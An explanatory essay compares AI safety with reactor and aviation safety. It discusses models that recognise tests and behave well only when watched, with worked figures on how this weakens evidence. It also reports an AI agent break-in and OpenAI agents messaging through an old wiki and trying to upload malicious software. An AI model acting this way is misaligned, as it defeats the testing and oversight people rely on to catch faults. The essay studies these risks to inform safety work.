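Engineers could explain the RBMK's explosion using neutron physics, even if they disagreed about details. AI developers can't yet explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal numbers, so they have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write in plain language. They may be losing access to that reasoning. In *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, Lovely (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI trained Astra with a technique that makes models more capable but harder to understand. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the break-in, wrote that "this may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". If agents stopped writing out their plans, the next investigation would be much harder than METR's.

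AI also changes faster than the people responsible for its safety can easily follow, whereas reactor and airliner designs stay in use for decades. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow, amid fears that safety measures were falling behind, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

Unlike a reactor, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose developers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would fail each test half the time. Seven passes in a row would bring their estimate below 1 per cent. But suppose a misaligned model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It would fail half of the rest, or 5 per cent of all tests, so the developers would need 90 passes in a row to reach the same confidence.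 If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, passing gives no evidence that the model is aligned.

One of AI's real advantages over nuclear power is that running ninety tests is feasible, whereas engineers cannot destroy ninety reactors to study how they fail. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model, change one condition at a time and repeat the moments before a failure. They can also look for the signs that let a model recognise a test, then remove them. That would make tests more informative against a model that is sometimes fooled, but it would not help against a superintelligence that was never fooled. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree partly about whether such a system is possible.

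Developers can also quickly withdraw a faulty model from their own servers, but if they have published its weights, the internal numbers needed to run it, they can't recall the copies. If the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is right that public models are only months behind the best, withdrawing a dangerous model may delay the danger by only a few months.

AI also produces many small failures to learn from. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) noted that the immediate consequences of the break-in were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. The Foundation for American Innovation compares the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a Cornell graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself so fast that it jammed about 6,000 computers, roughly a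 tenth of the network. The accident did relatively little harm and the student's motives were understandable, and the American authorities used it to prepare for deliberate attacks. Five weeks later they announced an emergency response team, which started with four part-time staff.

Small failures are useful only if the right people hear about them. In their September essay, Kapoor and Narayanan mention other cases that became known in the preceding weeks, in which OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to exchange messages and tried to upload malicious software to a public code repository. Even after the Morris worm, which nobody could hide, it took more than fifteen years to build an international network of response teams that trusted each other. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that there will be that much time with AI.
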